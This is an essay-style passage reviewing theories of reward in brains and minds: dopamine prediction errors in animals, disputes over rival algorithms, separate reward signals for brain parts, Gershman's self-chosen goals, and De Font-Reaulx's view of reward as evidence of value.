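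*Evidentialism about Reward* (De Font-Reaulx, 2026) gives the example of a mouse that hears a sound and then gets cheese worth 1. With no discounting and no reward expected at first, the cheese produces an error of 1 + 0 − 0 = 1. Suppose the mouse learns at once that cheese follows the sound, so that the sound now has a value of 1. Next time, the cheese produces an error of 1 + 0 − 1 = 0. The sound produces an error of 0 + 1 − 0 = 1, because it is unexpected and predicts cheese. If the cheese then doesn't come, the error is 0 + 0 − 1 = −1.

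Dopamine neurons in monkeys showed this pattern with juice. They fired when unexpected juice arrived, but after training they fired at the signal that predicted it, and their activity dropped if the juice didn't come. Haas (2023) says in *The Evaluative Mind* that this discovery led researchers to apply reinforcement learning to vision, attention, memory and decision-making. The match between the algorithm and the neurons was a much more impressive success than fitting a reward to behaviour, because the algorithm already existed and the neurons could have fired differently.

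Researchers have since disputed how much the theory explains. In 2022, Huijeong Jeong, Vijay Namboodiri and colleagues reported in *Science* that a different algorithm better fitted dopamine release in mice. Their algorithm looks back from a reward to find its likely cause, instead of predicting future rewards. Lechen Qian, Naoshige Uchida and colleagues replied in *Nature Neuroscience* in 2025 with an experiment that added extra rewards. The mice's dopamine response to the original signal fell when the extra rewards came without warning, but not when another signal preceded them. They found that prediction errors could explain both results and the rival algorithm could not. Their explanation requires an assumption about how mice represent the time between trials. That assumption is adjustable, so accounting for both kinds of extra reward makes it more convincing than accounting for only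 one would.

Another finding limits the theory but does not refute it. In *Nature* in 2025, Francesca Greenstreet and colleagues reported that dopamine in one part of the mouse brain responded to unexpected actions rather than unexpected rewards. This signal helped mice repeat earlier actions, whether or not those actions had been rewarded. Dopamine may therefore help animals learn habits as well as values.

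Even if the original theory is entirely correct, it describes how animals learn, not whether they maximise anything. A pigeon could adjust its choices with perfect prediction errors and still match rather than maximise. Dopamine signals also do not explain what makes something rewarding. A video game supplies points, but nothing outside an animal sets how rewarding an apple is. Haas says that brains must somehow turn tastes and other sensations into rewards, but leaves open how. Haas defends the modest view that minds both represent facts about things and evaluate them as better or worse, and finds too little evidence that evaluation comes before everything else in the mind.

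### Separate rewards for separate parts of a brain

Some critics accept that brains learn from reward but doubt that one reward signal can train a whole brain. A young bird learning to sing, for example, needs more reward when it sings well so that its song improves. But it also has to decide whether to practise or look for food, and practice matters most when it sings badly. After a bad song, a single reward signal would have to be low to improve the singing and high to encourage practice. A brain can avoid this conflict by sending one signal to the part that controls the song and another to the part that chooses between practising and looking for food.

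Perception poses a different difficulty, because it makes sense for a brain to train perception on accuracy rather than on how pleasant its conclusions are. Suppose someone wakes up, sees a huge spider running towards them and is terrified. A learning system that changed the whole brain to prevent such bad moments might teach them to avoid spiders, but it might also teach them to mistake spiders for something harmless. They would then feel better, but a spider could still bite them.

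These arguments are persuasive about how to build a brain-like system, but weaker against the idea that all the separate signals serve one outer reward. A bird that sings well and eats well may leave more offspring, so natural selection could have given it separate signals for singing and eating. In principle, an agent with enough time might also discover from a single reward that practice brings more reward later. But a defender who relies on evolution to supply the extra signals cannot also claim that one simple reward was enough to teach the bird within its lifetime.

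### People who choose their own goals

People also seem to invent goals for themselves, such as finishing a puzzle, and lose interest once they have achieved them. Gershman proposes that an agent could choose among goals with a "subjective function", which depends on what the agent currently believes and not only on the outside world. The main example is the expected total of future prediction errors:

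U = V − V̂

V is the expected discounted reward from pursuing a goal in a certain way, and V̂, which stays fixed in the calculation, is the agent's current estimate of V. Suppose a squirrel could get 0.9 from learning to reach a difficult branch but expects only 0.2. U is then 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7. Once the squirrel has mastered the jump and expects 0.9, U is 0, and it moves on to something else. An ordinary reward maximiser would keep going back to the branch for as long as doing so gave reward.

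Gershman uses this idea to explain several findings about people, including that they often prefer pay that rises over time, even if it adds up to less. Someone might choose yearly salaries of $20,000, $30,000 and $40,000 over $40,000, $32,000 and $24,000, although the second series pays $6,000 more in total and pays more of it early. This choice doesn't maximise discounted income, but it makes sense if the person enjoys improvements.

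The theory predicts that agents will seek information when they are too pessimistic and avoid it when they are too optimistic. If we inferred their optimism from whether they avoided information, no result could contradict the theory, but sometimes we can measure optimism separately. Gershman notes that people at risk of Huntington's disease tend to underestimate their risk and to avoid genetic testing. The theory's explanation of the pigeons' behaviour is less secure, because it requires them to have underestimated their reward, and the evidence for that is indirect.

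Gershman points out that any agent of this kind is equivalent to one with a single fixed reward, if we include its goals and beliefs in the description of its situation, so the proposal doesn't refute reward maximisation. The two-level version still has practical advantages, such as letting the agent concentrate on one goal at a time. The proposal challenges the idea that a simple reward from outside explains human goals but, like other challenges, leaves the encoding claim intact.

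### Reward as evidence of value

De Font-Reaulx argues that theories of reward in humans have required reward to play two roles. It is supposed to be both a simple signal that teaches the brain, such as the taste of sugar, and what a person ultimately tries to achieve. If the simple signal plays both roles, then love and science are only ways to get more of it, and the ideal life might consist of pressing a button that produces it. If our considered goals are the reward instead, we need to explain how we learned those goals without already having something to aim at.

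De Font-Reaulx's solution is that reward signals are evidence about a hidden quantity, "basic value", which the mind tries to estimate and maximise. De Font-Reaulx compares them to signals from the retina, which help us judge how far away a tree is but are not themselves the distance. On this view, a reward produced by pressing a button is like an optical illusion, which we can discount once we know its cause. Evidence other than reward also counts, so someone who wants a doughnut may want it less after reading that it contains 600 calories, even before taking a bite.

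The usual learning algorithm still works if the reward signals are right on average. If they are systematically misleading, it can converge on the wrong values. For example, someone's basic value might be healthy eating while their reward signal responds to sugar. This could explain why people sometimes regret following their rewards, which is puzzling if rewards are what they wanted.

The doughnut isn't a decisive test, because someone who maximises ordinary reward might also expect to feel ill or guilty later. De Font-Reaulx defines basic value by its role in motivation and says it need not correspond to anything in the world, just as a person could devote their life to holiness even if nothing is holy. This definition avoids the debate about whether values are real, but it makes basic value hard to measure separately from what people want. Researchers would have to specify which signals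 count as evidence of basic value, and how strongly, before they could use it to predict choices.
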